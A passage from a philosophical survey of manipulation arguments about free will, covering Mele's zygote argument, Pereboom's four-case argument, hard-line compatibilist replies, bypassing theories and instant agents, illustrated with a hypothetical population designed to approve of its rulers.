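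Schlosser answers that we should begin to doubt our judgement if the part of the story that prompts it is not what makes it true. Without that part, only ordinary determinism remains, and an opponent has no reason to assume that this makes Ernie unfree. The comparison with the dye supports Schlosser up to a point. Engineers trust the dye because they have cut castings open and found cracks beneath it, but nobody has an independent way of checking whether Ernie is free. Kearns's four variants don't quite refute Todd, however, because they are like castings without dye, and Todd would expect people to overlook the lack of freedom in them. The exchange leaves the incompatibilist with an intuition about a single kind of case and a disputed explanation of it.

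### Is the argument valid?

Mickelson raises a different objection, that the premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic world is free. The conclusion is that determinism *precludes* freedom, which means that the laws are what prevents it. No carp in a pond can sing, but the pond is not what prevents them. If constitutive luck makes everybody unfree whatever the laws are, both premises could be true and the conclusion false. The objection also applies to Pereboom's argument if its claim about the best explanation is removed.

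Mickelson raised this objection as a commentator at a workshop in 2012. Mele had already dropped the "because" clause from premise 1 in the version he presented there, but his conclusion was still that determinism precludes responsibility. In 2013 he changed the conclusion to the claim that, in any possible deterministic world, no human being who develops from a normal human zygote is responsible for anything. In a 2019 version, he also made premise 2 a conditional: if Ernie is not responsible for anything he does, then no such human being in a deterministic world is either. Mickelson (2020) agrees in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* that this last version is valid.

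Restoring the original conclusion requires adding a premise that determinism is what makes Ernie unfree. Mickelson thinks the only way to defend this premise without borrowing another argument for incompatibilism is to show that determinism best explains why Ernie is unfree. Pereboom accepts that burden in the four-case argument, while Mele had tried to avoid it. Gabriel De Marco conceded in 2016 that the original argument was invalid and proposed two other ways to rescue it. Mickelson replies that the first repeats a repair Mickelson had already suggested and that the second is also invalid.

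How much is lost by accepting the weaker conclusion depends partly on what "incompatibilism" means. If it is the view that nobody in a deterministic world is free, the repaired argument still supports it. Mele uses the word this way, while Mickelson holds that it traditionally includes a claim about why nobody is free. The question about designed people is largely unaffected, because it depends on premise 2, which every version of the argument keeps in some form. If Ernie and Bernie are equally free or equally unfree, so are the designed population and its twins, whatever the explanation.

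### Todd's weaker argument

Many people hesitate to say that Ernie deserves no blame whatever for stealing the wallet. Todd thinks that incompatibilists don't need them to say it. Suppose a witness sees the theft and rates Ernie's blameworthiness at seven out of ten. Then she learns about Diana. If she lowers her rating even to six, Todd can use her judgement. De Marco and Cyr set out his argument in this way:

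1. If Ernie's blameworthiness is reduced, then everyone's is reduced if determinism is true.
2. If determinism reduces blameworthiness, compatibilism is false.
3. Ernie's blameworthiness is reduced.
4. So compatibilism is false.

The second line is the surprising one, because compatibilists say only that people in a deterministic world can be responsible, not that they are as responsible as anyone could be. Todd challenges compatibilists to name something about determinism that would reduce blame without removing it. They might cite the factors beyond our control that have shaped our characters. But in a deterministic world such factors have shaped them completely, and Todd can't see why a complete lack of control should lower the rating by only a point or two.

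De Marco and Cyr describe three replies open to a compatibilist. She can give the hard-line reply that Ernie is as much to blame as Bernie and that Bernie is fully to blame. She can say that Diana's involvement reduces Ernie's blame in a way that determinism alone would not. Or, like Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney, she can accept that determinism reduces blame but deny that this refutes compatibilism. In *Manipulation and mitigation*, Khoury responds with a parallel argument *for* compatibilism, which he considers as strong as Todd's and therefore enough to neutralise it.

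The third way out seems open to a compatibilist who can meet Todd's challenge. Everyday excuses often reduce blame without cancelling it, and learning how a thief became one can soften our anger without removing it. But if determinism is true, the reduction applies to every wrongdoer. An ordinary thief then deserves six out of ten, and the seven applies to nobody.

The argument has a counterpart for approval. The designed population's approval counts for less than we first thought, and the twins do not relevantly differ from that population, so their approval counts for less too. This is easier to believe than the claim that neither group's approval counts at all. It is also much less threatening, because nothing corresponds to Todd's second premise, and approval that counts for less can still count for a great deal.

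### Does Diana have to be certain?

Mele's Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, but no real designer will ever know that much. Some philosophers have therefore examined what happens to the argument without determinism or without perfect knowledge.

De Marco and Cyr discuss what they call parallel cases, in which a manipulated person's action is undetermined. In one, somebody replaces the values of Paru, a sweet-natured woman, with those of a killer overnight. The next day, the past and the laws of nature leave three possibilities open: she kills her neighbour Peter, she kills Peter's twin Pecker, or she falls unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter. Paru could have chosen differently, which many libertarians require for responsibility, but she does not seem responsible. If she isn't, manipulation is a problem for libertarians as well as for compatibilists.

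Doing the same with Ernie is much harder. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed parallel case of original design, and they doubt it is easy to describe such an agent who meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems unfree. This may be because, if Ernie could really have handed the wallet in, Diana only created someone who might steal it. Chance therefore restores less confidence in Paru, who resembles the rewritten population, than in Ernie, who resembles the designed one.

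Deery and Nahmias challenge the designer's perfect knowledge. They argue that, contrary to what philosophers tend to assume, even a very powerful mind could not predict everything in a deterministic universe with laws like ours, because no information travels faster than light.

They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall. The last one should hit a switch that lights a New Year sign at midnight. Just as you push the first domino, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and knocks out the switch before the sign can light. Everything may be fully determined, but you could not have known about the flare when you pushed the domino, because nothing from it had reached you.

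Diana has the same trouble on a larger scale. Whatever happens at the end of thirty years can depend on events up to thirty light-years away at the moment she makes the zygote, and news of those events has not reached her. Suppose a distant civilisation sends a message at that moment. It arrives shortly before Ernie is due to find the wallet, and he stays at home to watch the news. Deery and Nahmias add that small differences can have large effects in brains and societies, so her predictions become less reliable the further ahead she looks. They conclude that manipulation arguments could at most show that people lack freedom in deterministic worlds whose laws are unlike ours. (They also have an objection based on how Diana causes the theft, which does not depend on prediction.)

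An incompatibilist could say that Diana makes her best guess and gets lucky. Deery and Nahmias reply that she then hardly controls Ernie, and that few people would think him unfree. The incompatibilist could instead say that Diana stands outside the universe and sees all of it. Deery and Nahmias reply that the story is then about divine predestination and no longer about determinism alone, and that someone has to explain how such a being acts on physical things.

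De Marco and Cyr answer briefly in a note. A reader may still judge that the victim is not responsible even if there was a small chance that he would pass out instead of acting. His manipulator would not then have known for certain what he would do, so the judgement does not seem to require perfect prediction. Deery and Nahmias, who had anticipated something like this, object that the manipulator in such stories still knows that the only possibilities are the planned act and the loss of consciousness, and that she could not know even this in a universe like ours.

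They are probably right about the stories as philosophers have told them. But it would be odd if whether Ernie is to blame depended on whether Diana was certain or nearly certain that her plan would work. Suppose she gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and it succeeds. If Ernie would have been blameless had she been certain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mishap that never occurred can hardly make him blameworthy. By contrast, if parents merely hope that their son will become a pickpocket like his uncle, nobody would excuse the son for that reason. Our inclination to excuse Ernie may fade gradually as Diana's control weakens.

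### Designers who can only shift the odds

The engineers of a designed population don't need Diana's foresight. Suppose they design 10,000 children, each with a 95 per cent chance of growing up to approve of the council. They can't tell which children will dissent, but if the cases are independent, they can be almost sure that between 9,400 and 9,600 will approve, which is all they wanted. An event that affects everybody at once, such as a famine that the council handles badly, could make this forecast wrong.

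Engineers who insist on unanimity would have to keep watching people and correct anyone who began to disagree. Deery and Nahmias accept that their argument leaves this kind of control possible, but they point out that determinism is nothing like it, since determinism does not guarantee a result regardless of what people try to do. Such control would also be interference of the kind that Plum suffers in Case 1, rather than original design.

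If the engineers do leave their people alone, one of the few hundred dissenters might be a man who turned against the council when officials made him a tanner. He resembles Kearns's rebellious Ernie, and hardly anyone would deny that his dissent is his own. His sister has the same design and still approves. If she too would have changed her mind after a year in the tannery, it is hard to claim that his dissent is his own but her approval is the engineers'. But the five per cent who dissent might instead do so because random faults in the engineering make them hate the council whatever it does. In that case, the sister's approval was uncertain in advance only as a putt is for one of Kane's golfers, and the odds don't show whether she would notice if the council governed badly.

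## The reply that designed people are responsible like anyone else

The tanner and his sister share a design, though only she approves of the council. Suppose she cheats him out of his share of their mother's house. A hard-liner says that she is to blame, exactly as much as her undesigned twin would be. Hard-liners say the same about Ernie, and even about Plum in the story with the button, so they reject the first premise of the manipulation argument.

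They usually do this because they expect the search for a relevant difference to fail. Michael McKenna wrote in 2008 that "a crafty incompatibilist can simply alter her manipulation case", a remark that Moore (2024) quotes in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*. If a soft-liner finds a condition that the victim doesn't meet, an opponent can change the story so that the victim meets it.

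### Frankfurt and the present will

Harry Frankfurt gives the simplest version of this reply. He looks only at how a person's will is organised when she acts, not at how it came to be that way. In a passage from 2002 that Moore quotes, Frankfurt imagines a manipulator who gives somebody an entirely new character, and he holds the manipulated person responsible for the choices that follow from it. He argues that circumstances outside our control shape everybody and sometimes change people radically without making them less responsible. He thinks it does not matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's plans.

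On this view all three populations are equally responsible, which is hardest to accept for the population whose values were rewritten. For example, a woman might be hiding a critic of the council in her cellar. During the night somebody rewrites her values, and at breakfast she hands the critic over to the officials. She remembers hiding him but can no longer see why she did. Frankfurt has to blame her as much as he would blame a lifelong supporter of the council who did the same.

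Other hard-liners have tried to make such verdicts easier to accept. De Marco and Cyr report that some point to new parents and religious converts whose values changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and whom we still hold responsible. The comparison helps a little, although a convert, unlike the woman with the cellar, has usually heard something that struck him as true. McKenna suggested in 2004 that victims of mid-life manipulation are fully responsible for what they do but responsible for fewer things. The lifelong supporter may be responsible for having become someone who would betray a fugitive, while the rewritten woman is not. Cyr argues that compatibilists must hold some of these victims responsible to a lesser degree. Montminy and Tinney say the same of Plum, because the button makes it harder for him to do the right thing.

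These concessions hardly affect the designed population. Its members grow up with their values, test them in their dealings with brothers and neighbours, and can strengthen or weaken them just as their twins can. They have the same opportunity to become responsible for their characters.

In another passage that Moore quotes, Khoury gives a more general argument for the hard line. Compatibilists believe that some deterministic process is enough to produce a responsible person. Whatever that process is, a manipulator could presumably bring it about, and it would still be enough. The argument works better for original design than for rewriting. A compatibilist who thinks that responsibility requires a normal childhood can say that nobody acquires one overnight. But Ernie had a normal childhood, and so did the designed people. To excuse them, a compatibilist would have to say that responsibility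 requires that nobody intended the outcome of the process.

A hard-liner about Ernie doesn't have to agree with Frankfurt that a person's history is irrelevant to responsibility. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a critical notice of a book by Mele, accepts that responsibility depends on history but still holds that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

### McKenna's reversal

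Pereboom's argument starts with the button and ends with the ordinary man. McKenna's reply, *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), goes in the other direction. De Marco and Cyr summarise it, and its steps are these:

1. Start with the ordinary Plum of Case 4. An open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, so she should be undecided.
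2. By Pereboom's own account, no difference between neighbouring cases matters to responsibility.
3. So she should also be undecided about Plum in Cases 3, 2 and 1.
4. So she should not accept the premise that Plum is not responsible in Case 1.

McKenna needs to show only that nobody has established that Plum is not responsible. To help readers stay undecided, he emphasizes that Plum can feel remorse, ambivalence or pride about the killing, and may have had as rich a moral education as anyone. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) still describes the judgement he is resisting as attractive.

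Pereboom answers that an undecided inquirer should be willing to learn from the other cases. Ordinary Plum looks free partly because nobody can see what is causing his decision. In a 2005 passage that Moore quotes, Pereboom says he wrote the four cases partly to draw attention to such hidden causes.

Suppose the inquirer gives a 50 per cent chance that ordinary Plum is responsible, because she can see nothing that settles it. Her reaction to the button, taken alone, would lead her to say 10 per cent for manipulated Plum. She can't keep both figures if the two men must be alike in whether they are responsible. If she said 50 only because she had no evidence, then her reaction to the button is her only evidence, so she should end up near 10 for both men, and McKenna's reversal would fail.

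McKenna replies that an honest inventory has to include both the hidden causes and Plum's qualities as an agent, and that it will end in a stalemate. The inquirer already knew that ordinary Plum's decision had causes beyond his control, and she allowed for this when she said 50. If the button only makes the same fact more vivid, she would be counting it twice by going down to 10. The dispute therefore depends on whether she learns something from the button or is merely affected by it. McKenna suspects she is merely affected, because he thinks our intuitions grew up alongside our ordinary practices and become unreliable in circumstances as strange as Plum's.

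McKenna is content with a stalemate, since the incompatibilist is presenting the argument and has to show that it succeeds. Moore objects that a stalemate looks worse for compatibilists when they are compared with libertarians. Libertarians needn't weigh hidden determining causes against Plum's good qualities, because they deny that free decisions have such causes. But this is an advantage only if libertarians are right about how people decide, and Pereboom doesn't think they are.

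### Parents with plans

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, similarly reverses Mele's argument. John and Mary don't want a child. They use contraception correctly, but it fails, and Mary has a son called Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie does something wrong, which can again be stealing a wallet. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, and thinks it obvious that the failed contraception doesn't affect his responsibility. He thinks it would make no difference if the couple had wanted a baby, or a baby with particular traits. Fischer then supposes that they had sex at a precise moment because they believed this would lead their son to steal the wallet, and that they intended him to steal it. He still sees no reason to excuse Ernie. He thinks it also wouldn't matter if one person had made these plans instead of a couple, and that this person could be Diana.

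The stages gradually add intentions, but nobody has power over Ernie's future until Diana arrives. John and Mary believe they are fixing their son's future, and they turn out to be right, but nothing in the story explains how they could know. They are like a gambler who wills the roulette ball to land on 17 and sees it land there. A reader who excuses Ernie because Diana *controlled* his life can therefore agree with Fischer about every version of the parents.

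Fischer's second story avoids this problem. Mary goes to a clinic that is short of zygotes, and a random-number generator decides whether she or another woman will get one. Mary wins, and while she sleeps a mindless robot implants the zygote that becomes Ernie. Everything after the draw is deterministic. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie's life, and can't see how this could affect Ernie's responsibility. Diana does have her knowledge in this version, but the story adds it at the same time as her plans, and a reader who thinks Mele's Ernie isn't responsible will deny that the replacement makes no difference.

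Knowledge and intention can be considered separately. Suppose a nurse at the clinic foresees everything the child will do, but has no interest in it and merely watches the robot work. Her knowledge doesn't excuse Ernie. If Fischer is right about the parents, their intentions don't excuse him either. Someone who has both the knowledge and the intention, and acts on them, shares the blame for the theft. The incompatibilist has to defend the further claim that this reduces Ernie's blame.

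Fischer concludes only that there is a stalemate, of a kind common in philosophy. Someone who starts by admitting that they can't rule out being a brain in a vat may conclude that they know nothing about the world around them, while someone who starts from the fact that they have hands may conclude that they are not a brain in a vat. Similarly, one can start with Diana or with the parents, and the zygote argument gives no reason to choose one over the other. Fischer grants that the parents' story doesn't support compatibilism by itself, and offers it as reassurance to people who already have other reasons for being compatibilists.

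### Why so many readers excuse Ernie and Plum

If Ernie and Plum really are responsible, hard-liners should be able to explain why so many people think otherwise. Fischer thinks these people are reacting to a loss of autonomy. He can say they feel that Ernie's life is not quite his own and express this by calling him blameless. Frankfurt can't accept this explanation as it stands, because he thinks autonomy doesn't depend on origins either. The explanation also defends designed people's responsibility by casting doubt on their autonomy, and autonomy may matter more to someone deciding how far to respect their approval.

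A second explanation is that readers are angry with the manipulator. They blame the neuroscientists for White's death and may assume that this leaves no blame for Plum, but two people can both be fully to blame for one killing, as when one hires the other. To avoid this problem, Mele stipulates that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself. De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no manipulator. Natalie is a kind woman until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night. She wakes with the values of a killer, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If readers excuse Natalie, anger at a manipulator can't be the reason.

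This counts against the anger explanation for rewritten people, who resemble Natalie, but not for people designed from the start. Without Diana, Ernie's story becomes Bernie's, and few readers would excuse Bernie unless they already thought determinism was an excuse. The inclination to excuse Ernie therefore seems to depend on Diana. That fits the anger explanation, but it fits equally well with the view that her control really excuses him.

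People angry at the manipulator can also confuse whether somebody deserves blame with who is entitled to blame him. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will kill a man for selfish reasons. It seems wrong for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that compatibilism is false and Ernie isn't blameworthy. King replies, in De Marco and Cyr's summary, that if Ernie weren't blameworthy, it would be equally wrong for anybody to blame him, whereas it seems especially wrong for God to do so. McKenna's *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* also defends the compatibilist here. The compatibilists seem right about the tanner's sister. If her engineers had foreseen and wanted her fraud, they would be in no position to reproach her for it, but her brother could.

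### Seeing the choice from the inside

Moore discusses Sofia Jeppsson's 2020 reply to Pereboom at length. Jeppsson attributes the inclination to excuse Plum to how philosophers tell the story. She compares him with the holographic doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager*. An engineer wrote the program that ultimately determines what the Doctor does, but viewers rarely think about it. They watch him weigh his options and judge him as they would a human doctor. Jeppsson thinks they are right to do so. Even if Plum knew about his programming, that wouldn't help him decide whether to kill White. He would still have to consider the reasons for and against. She argues that when we judge him, we should put ourselves in his position instead of looking at him from outside as the last link in a chain of causes.

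Not everyone would extend this to machines. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots can't be appropriate targets of blame, because products of engineering can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. If that is true of anything engineers produce, the designed people may not be responsible either. A hard-liner would ask why engineering should matter if the product weighs reasons as well as anyone else.

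Moore first objects that compatibilists accept both descriptions of Plum, so they have no right to favour the one from inside. This is a reasonable complaint about the television example. Viewers may judge the Doctor responsible only because they have forgotten his program, and whether forgetting it improves their judgement depends on whether the program is relevant to his responsibility, which is the point in dispute.

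Two further objections appeal to illusion and ignorance. In Moore's example of illusion, the scientist stimulates Plum's brain so that Plum seems to see the ocean and feel sand under his feet, although he is in an operating chair. We trust the view from outside over Plum's experience, and Moore thinks we should do the same when the scientist makes Plum feel that he is freely killing White. In the example of ignorance, a bear cub stands tall and sees a wolf run away. The cub feels powerful because it hasn't noticed its mother standing behind it.

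Neither comparison quite fits Plum's murder of White. The wolf would have run away whatever the cub did, but White would have lived if Plum had decided to spare her. Plum on the imaginary beach is wrong about where he is. When he murders White, he is right that he wants her dead and that he weighed the reasons, though he may be wrong about where his selfishness came from. Designed people could be right even about that, because their engineers may have told them.

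### The Body Manipulator

Moore's main argument against the hard line uses a series of cases that starts further back than Pereboom's. In the first, a scientist attaches a device to Plum's arm, presses a button, and makes the arm rise and shoot White while Plum watches in bewilderment. Nobody, including Frankfurt, would blame Plum for this. In the next case, the device is attached to the motor neurons in his brain that control the arm, and he is still not to blame. Later cases move it further back, one neuron at a time, until it affects the parts of his brain that he reasons with.

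At first the scientist's stimulation produces only a sudden, reflex-like intention to shoot. When it acts a little earlier in the causal chain, it gives Plum a desire to kill White and selfish reasons for doing so, but suppresses his moral reasoning. When it acts earlier still, Plum considers the moral reasons, but the selfish ones outweigh them. Finally the scientist also makes him want to be the kind of person who has this desire, so he passes Frankfurt's test and the others. Moore finds it incredible that one more stimulation could turn a puppet into a murderer, and concludes that Plum is not responsible at any stage.

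The series does challenge Frankfurt, for whom the last stimulation may determine whether Plum is responsible. But an argument by small steps proves less than it seems to, since a man can go bald even though losing one hair never makes him bald. A hard-liner can say that Plum becomes responsible by degrees, as his own reasoning plays a larger part in producing his actions. In the arm case it plays no part. The same may be true in at least one of the later cases, because Moore describes a stimulation that gives Plum a selfish desire and *simultaneously* makes his motor neurons fire. If the scientist fires them directly, the desire does not cause the action. In Pereboom's Case 1, by contrast, the button works through Plum's deliberation.

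Small steps can also lead to the opposite verdict. Moore describes a series of cases from Maria Sekatskaya that starts with a colleague who tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White. In the next case, the colleague is a neuroscientist in disguise. Then Plum hallucinates the conversation, then he has a false memory of it, and in the last case the neuroscientist gives him the desire directly. Sekatskaya finds Plum responsible in every case. Moore concedes that the two series might cancel out, but proposes to break the tie with a test, on which a person is not responsible if forces beyond his control completely cause him to act. Compatibilists have always denied this, so the test gives them no reason to change their minds.

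### Responsible people as witnesses

If the hard line is right, an outsider would be wrong to treat the designed population as puppets. The tanner's sister owes him his share of the house. Her promises bind her, and if she refuses to help an official take bribes, she deserves as much credit as her twin would.

It doesn't follow that her agreement to the council's rule is valid consent. Moore tells a story about Jenni, who desperately wants to be an actress. A casting agent will give her work only if she sleeps with him. While she is deciding, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desire for the job, and she agrees. Moore uses the story against the hard line, because Jenni passes the compatibilist tests when she agrees and yet doesn't seem to have freely consented. But people who hear the story deny that her agreement gave the agent permission, and hardly anyone wonders whether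 to blame her. Even without the pill, the agent's abuse of his position would cast doubt on that permission. A hard-liner can agree that she didn't give permission and still regard her as a responsible person.

It also doesn't follow that the sister is a good judge of the council. A referee's mother is responsible for her praise of his performance, but her praise is weak evidence that he did well. Frankfurt's claim that origins don't matter concerns responsibility and autonomy, and it would be a poor rule for weighing evidence. Suppose two maps of a coast are identical, but one was made by a surveyor and the other by a land agent who had never been there and wanted to attract settlers. A sailor has reason to trust only the surveyor's map. The engineers chose the sister's values so that she would approve of the council, much as the land agent drew the coast to please settlers. Her undesigned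 twin may be no better informed, since the accidents that produced the twin's values didn't track the council's merits either.

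## Values that bypass a person's own judgement

Readers who can't accept Frankfurt's verdict on the woman who handed over the critic in her cellar must find a difference between her and a lifelong supporter of the council who did the same. By breakfast the two have the same values and reason equally well, so the difference must be in how they acquired those values.

### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

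In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr quotes Mele's original story about Beth, who is a philosopher there rather than a student. Her colleague Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists, who decide that Ann's priorities explain her output, and brainwashers, who give Beth the same priorities and remove any that compete with them. Cyr adds that Beth then stays late one evening to review a manuscript. Many people would give Ann credit for doing this but not Beth, although the two now have the same motives. Mele concludes that acting freely depends partly on a person's history, a view philosophers call historicism.

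Mele's later pair of cases involves murder. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he deliberately rid himself of his reservations. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed, and her character ruled out any desire to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, psychologists erased the values that conflicted with Chuck's and implanted his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, expect many readers to hold Chuck responsible for his murders and to excuse Sally.

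In a reversed case that De Marco and Cyr describe in their survey, manipulators make Chuck more like Sally, and he goes on to do charitable deeds he could not have contemplated before. Many people would deny him credit for those deeds, which suggests that readers who excuse Sally are not just being lenient because she used to be nice.

The contrast between Chuck and Sally is still somewhat unfair, because Chuck worked at becoming cruel, which few wrongdoers do. Readers may be responding to his effort as much as to what the psychologists did to Sally. Ann and Beth are a fairer comparison, because their story doesn't depend on Ann having trained herself to love long days of work.

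### What bypassing is

The best-known historicist explanation of these cases is that the new values bypassed Beth and Sally. An attitude bypasses someone if she acquires it through a process that does not engage her capacities for controlling her own mental life. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, quotes Mele's list of these capacities. People can strengthen or weaken a desire to fit their judgement of what is best, bring their emotions into line with that judgement, and stop their wishes from distorting their beliefs. They can also examine their values and change them if they think they should.

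Sally has all these capacities on the afternoon of the murder, but she did not use them in acquiring the values she acts on. If a friend had spent a year talking her into despising George, she would have used them, even if badly.

Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman have proposed that a person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting properly on how she acquired it. De Marco's counterexample is Sadie, a generous woman whom a surgeon secretly turns into a miser. The surgeon also weakens her dislike of such methods, without removing it. If she learned the truth, she might resent the operation but still not feel alienated from her miserliness. She meets Sharp and Wasserman's condition, yet she doesn't seem fully responsible for turning away the needy. The population whose values were rewritten overnight may be in the same position.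 If its members don't mind the change when they learn of it, they are judging it by the values it gave them.

### Carl's snacks

A bypassing view can't excuse every act that comes from an attitude produced by bypassing a person's judgement. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* rejects excusing all such acts as too simple, even with an exception for people who arranged or agreed to the bypassing. The smell of a bakery can make a passer-by hungry without involving her judgement, but she is still responsible if she breaks her diet.

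In Mele's example, Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. Every day he has a few medium-strength urges to snack, all resistible, and he sometimes gives in. Then a manipulator starts flashing subliminal messages at him, which produce about one extra urge a day. Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of these extra urges. It is implausible that he is to blame for giving in to a natural urge but not for giving in to one caused by the messages.

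Mele therefore excuses people only after a much more drastic change. In the version that Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates, a person is not responsible for an act if four things are all true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do anything of that kind.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, manipulation to which she did not consent, and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values, so that the act now attracts her.
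4. As a result, either she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or she can, but only because of implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

The inability in the fourth clause is the kind Martin Luther supposedly meant when he said he could do no other. He saw the reasons so clearly that no alternative was open to him, though his self-control was intact.

Sally meets all four clauses. Carl does not, because the messages leave his values almost as they were, and his old resolution still helps him resist. The woman with the cellar probably meets them, if she could never have wanted to betray a fugitive. Her neighbour might not, because although he used to grumble about the council, he would always have considered informing on someone to get his son a better trade. If he informs on someone the day after the rewriting, he does not meet the first clause, and Mele's condition does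 not settle whether he is to blame.

### The storm and the machine

The third clause mentions manipulation, but Mele intends the view to cover changes that nobody brought about. It therefore applies to Natalie, whom an electromagnetic storm turned into a killer overnight, because her new values bypassed her capacities just as Sally's did. If the two are equally blameless, Sally is excused because of how she acquired her values, not because psychologists planned the change. Likewise, the rewritten population would be no more or less responsible if a storm had changed their values that night instead.

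The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has used cases without a manipulator to argue against bypassing views. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, quotes Liu's version of Professor Plum, who grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals give him his character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways. Plum, who happens to think like an ordinary person and passes the usual compatibilist tests, kills White.

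Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Liu argues that a bypassing theorist who excuses Plum because the signals bypassed him must also excuse the ordinary man, and so give up compatibilism. If the theorist holds Plum responsible instead, Liu can put a manipulator behind the same signals. The theorist will then have to blame the manipulated Plum too, which makes her a hard-liner. Liu concludes that the machine's Plum is responsible, and that his case doesn't threaten a view that excuses people only when there is a manipulator.

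De Marco answers that the verdict depends on what the signals do. If they turn Plum overnight from a man who could never have wanted to hurt White into one who finds killing him attractive, he is not responsible. But ordinary people in a deterministic world have been through nothing like this, and determinism doesn't stop them from having or using the capacities on Mele's list. If the signals instead work like a friend's provoking remark, a comparison Liu makes, then Plum is responsible, and he would be even if a scientist had sent them. This is hardly a hard line, because most readers would say the same of Carl.

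Between these extremes, De Marco suggests that responsibility shrinks as the change becomes more severe, so bypassing theorists can say that the grumbling neighbour may be partly to blame. Someone whose values have been radically reversed may also become responsible for acting on the new ones once she has had a proper chance to shed them, learn to resist them or fit them in with her other values. On this view, the rewritten population is excused only for a while. But it matters which values the rewriting left untouched. The woman with the cellar can question her new loyalty to the officials if she still has her old tenderness towards frightened people. A chance to reconsider does much less to make her responsible if every value she could appeal to was given to her on the same night.

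De Marco's reply to Liu works well for a grown man whose values change, but Liu's Plum grows up among the signals. De Marco first assumes that the signals have never affected Plum before, then considers lifetimes of strong or weak signals. De Marco is not sure what readers would say if a manipulator gently nudged Plum towards killing White all his life, and points out that advertisers already do something similar on a smaller scale. In these variants, the signals alter values that Plum already has. If they supply his first values, they don't reverse any existing ones, and a bypassing theorist has no reason to excuse him, whether the signals come from a machine or a scientist. Liu is right that the bypassing theorist ends up taking the hard line in that case.

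### People with nothing to bypass

De Marco grants in a note that bypassing views give no grounds for excusing Ernie, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she created him. De Marco and Cyr agree, and suspect that this is why most recent attempts to excuse manipulated people focus on the manipulator instead.

A defender might broaden the definition so that values bypass a person if she gets them before she can assess them. Everyone's first values would then meet the definition. The tanner's sister got her liking for order from her engineers, and her undesigned twin got the same liking from ancestors, parents and a hard climate. Neither girl had a say, so the broader definition would excuse both of them, or neither if it also requires a sudden reversal.

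On bypassing views, therefore, the rewritten people have an excuse, at least for a time, but the designed people have no more excuse than their twins. This may surprise people who dislike the idea of designing anyone.

### Values that a person cannot shed

One of Mele's earlier ideas might apply to people designed from the start. In a 1995 book, he argued that a person possesses a value autonomously only if she is not compelled to have it. Roughly, she is compelled if the value bypassed her capacities, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she is now practically unable to shed the value.

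Mele illustrated the importance of being able to shed values with the example of Athena, who is magically created as an adult with beliefs, desires and values. She has no past, so she never had a chance to assess them, but she can shed any of them, just as most of us can refrain from acting on a resistible desire. Mele argued that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from possessing her values autonomously. Her ability to shed them seems to make up for her lack of a history.

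This suggests a test for designed people that does not require them to have had earlier values. The test is whether experience or argument could change the values they were given. Some engineers might make children like being told their trade, but leave the liking weak enough for a bad year in the tannery to wear it away. Others might make it so firm that no experience or argument could ever change it. The second group of children seem to own their liking less. The tanner's change of mind is some evidence that his liking was of the first kind, though he may have kept his original values and concluded that the council failed to live up to them.

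Ordinary people pose a problem for the test. A mother may be unable to stop loving her son, and most adults could not bring themselves to enjoy a child's pain. They did not reach these attitudes by weighing alternatives, and many would be horrified to find that they could shed them. If a value is not someone's own when they cannot shed it, then many of the values people most admire in one another are not their own. A bypassing theorist could say that the mother's love is hers because nature fixed it, whereas engineers fixed the designed child's liking. But that distinction depends on the presence of a designer, and the bypassing theorist had concluded from Natalie's case that designers don't matter.

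The test also doesn't settle who is to blame. As De Marco points out, being compelled to have an attitude is different from being compelled to act on it. The mother can't stop loving her son, but she can still report him for a robbery. If someone can't give up a value, that may be a reason to doubt that she governs herself in holding it, but it excuses what she does only if she also can't act against it. Both points apply equally to the undesigned twins, who have the same psychology as the designed people and would find the same values just as hard to give up.

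### Adults without a past

Philosophers call beings like Athena instant agents. Michael McKenna imagines another, Suzie, a healthy thirty-year-old woman created a moment ago. In Cyr's version, she is an exact duplicate of Ann, with false memories of years of philosophy. In Mele's "minuteling" cases, technicians grow cloned human bodies and exercise their muscles for years without waking them. They then give each body a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories, and it wakes up and lives for at most a minute. One minuteling faces an urgent moral decision, in the same situation as the person whose psychology he has. Mele does not know whether the minuteling is responsible for what he decides.

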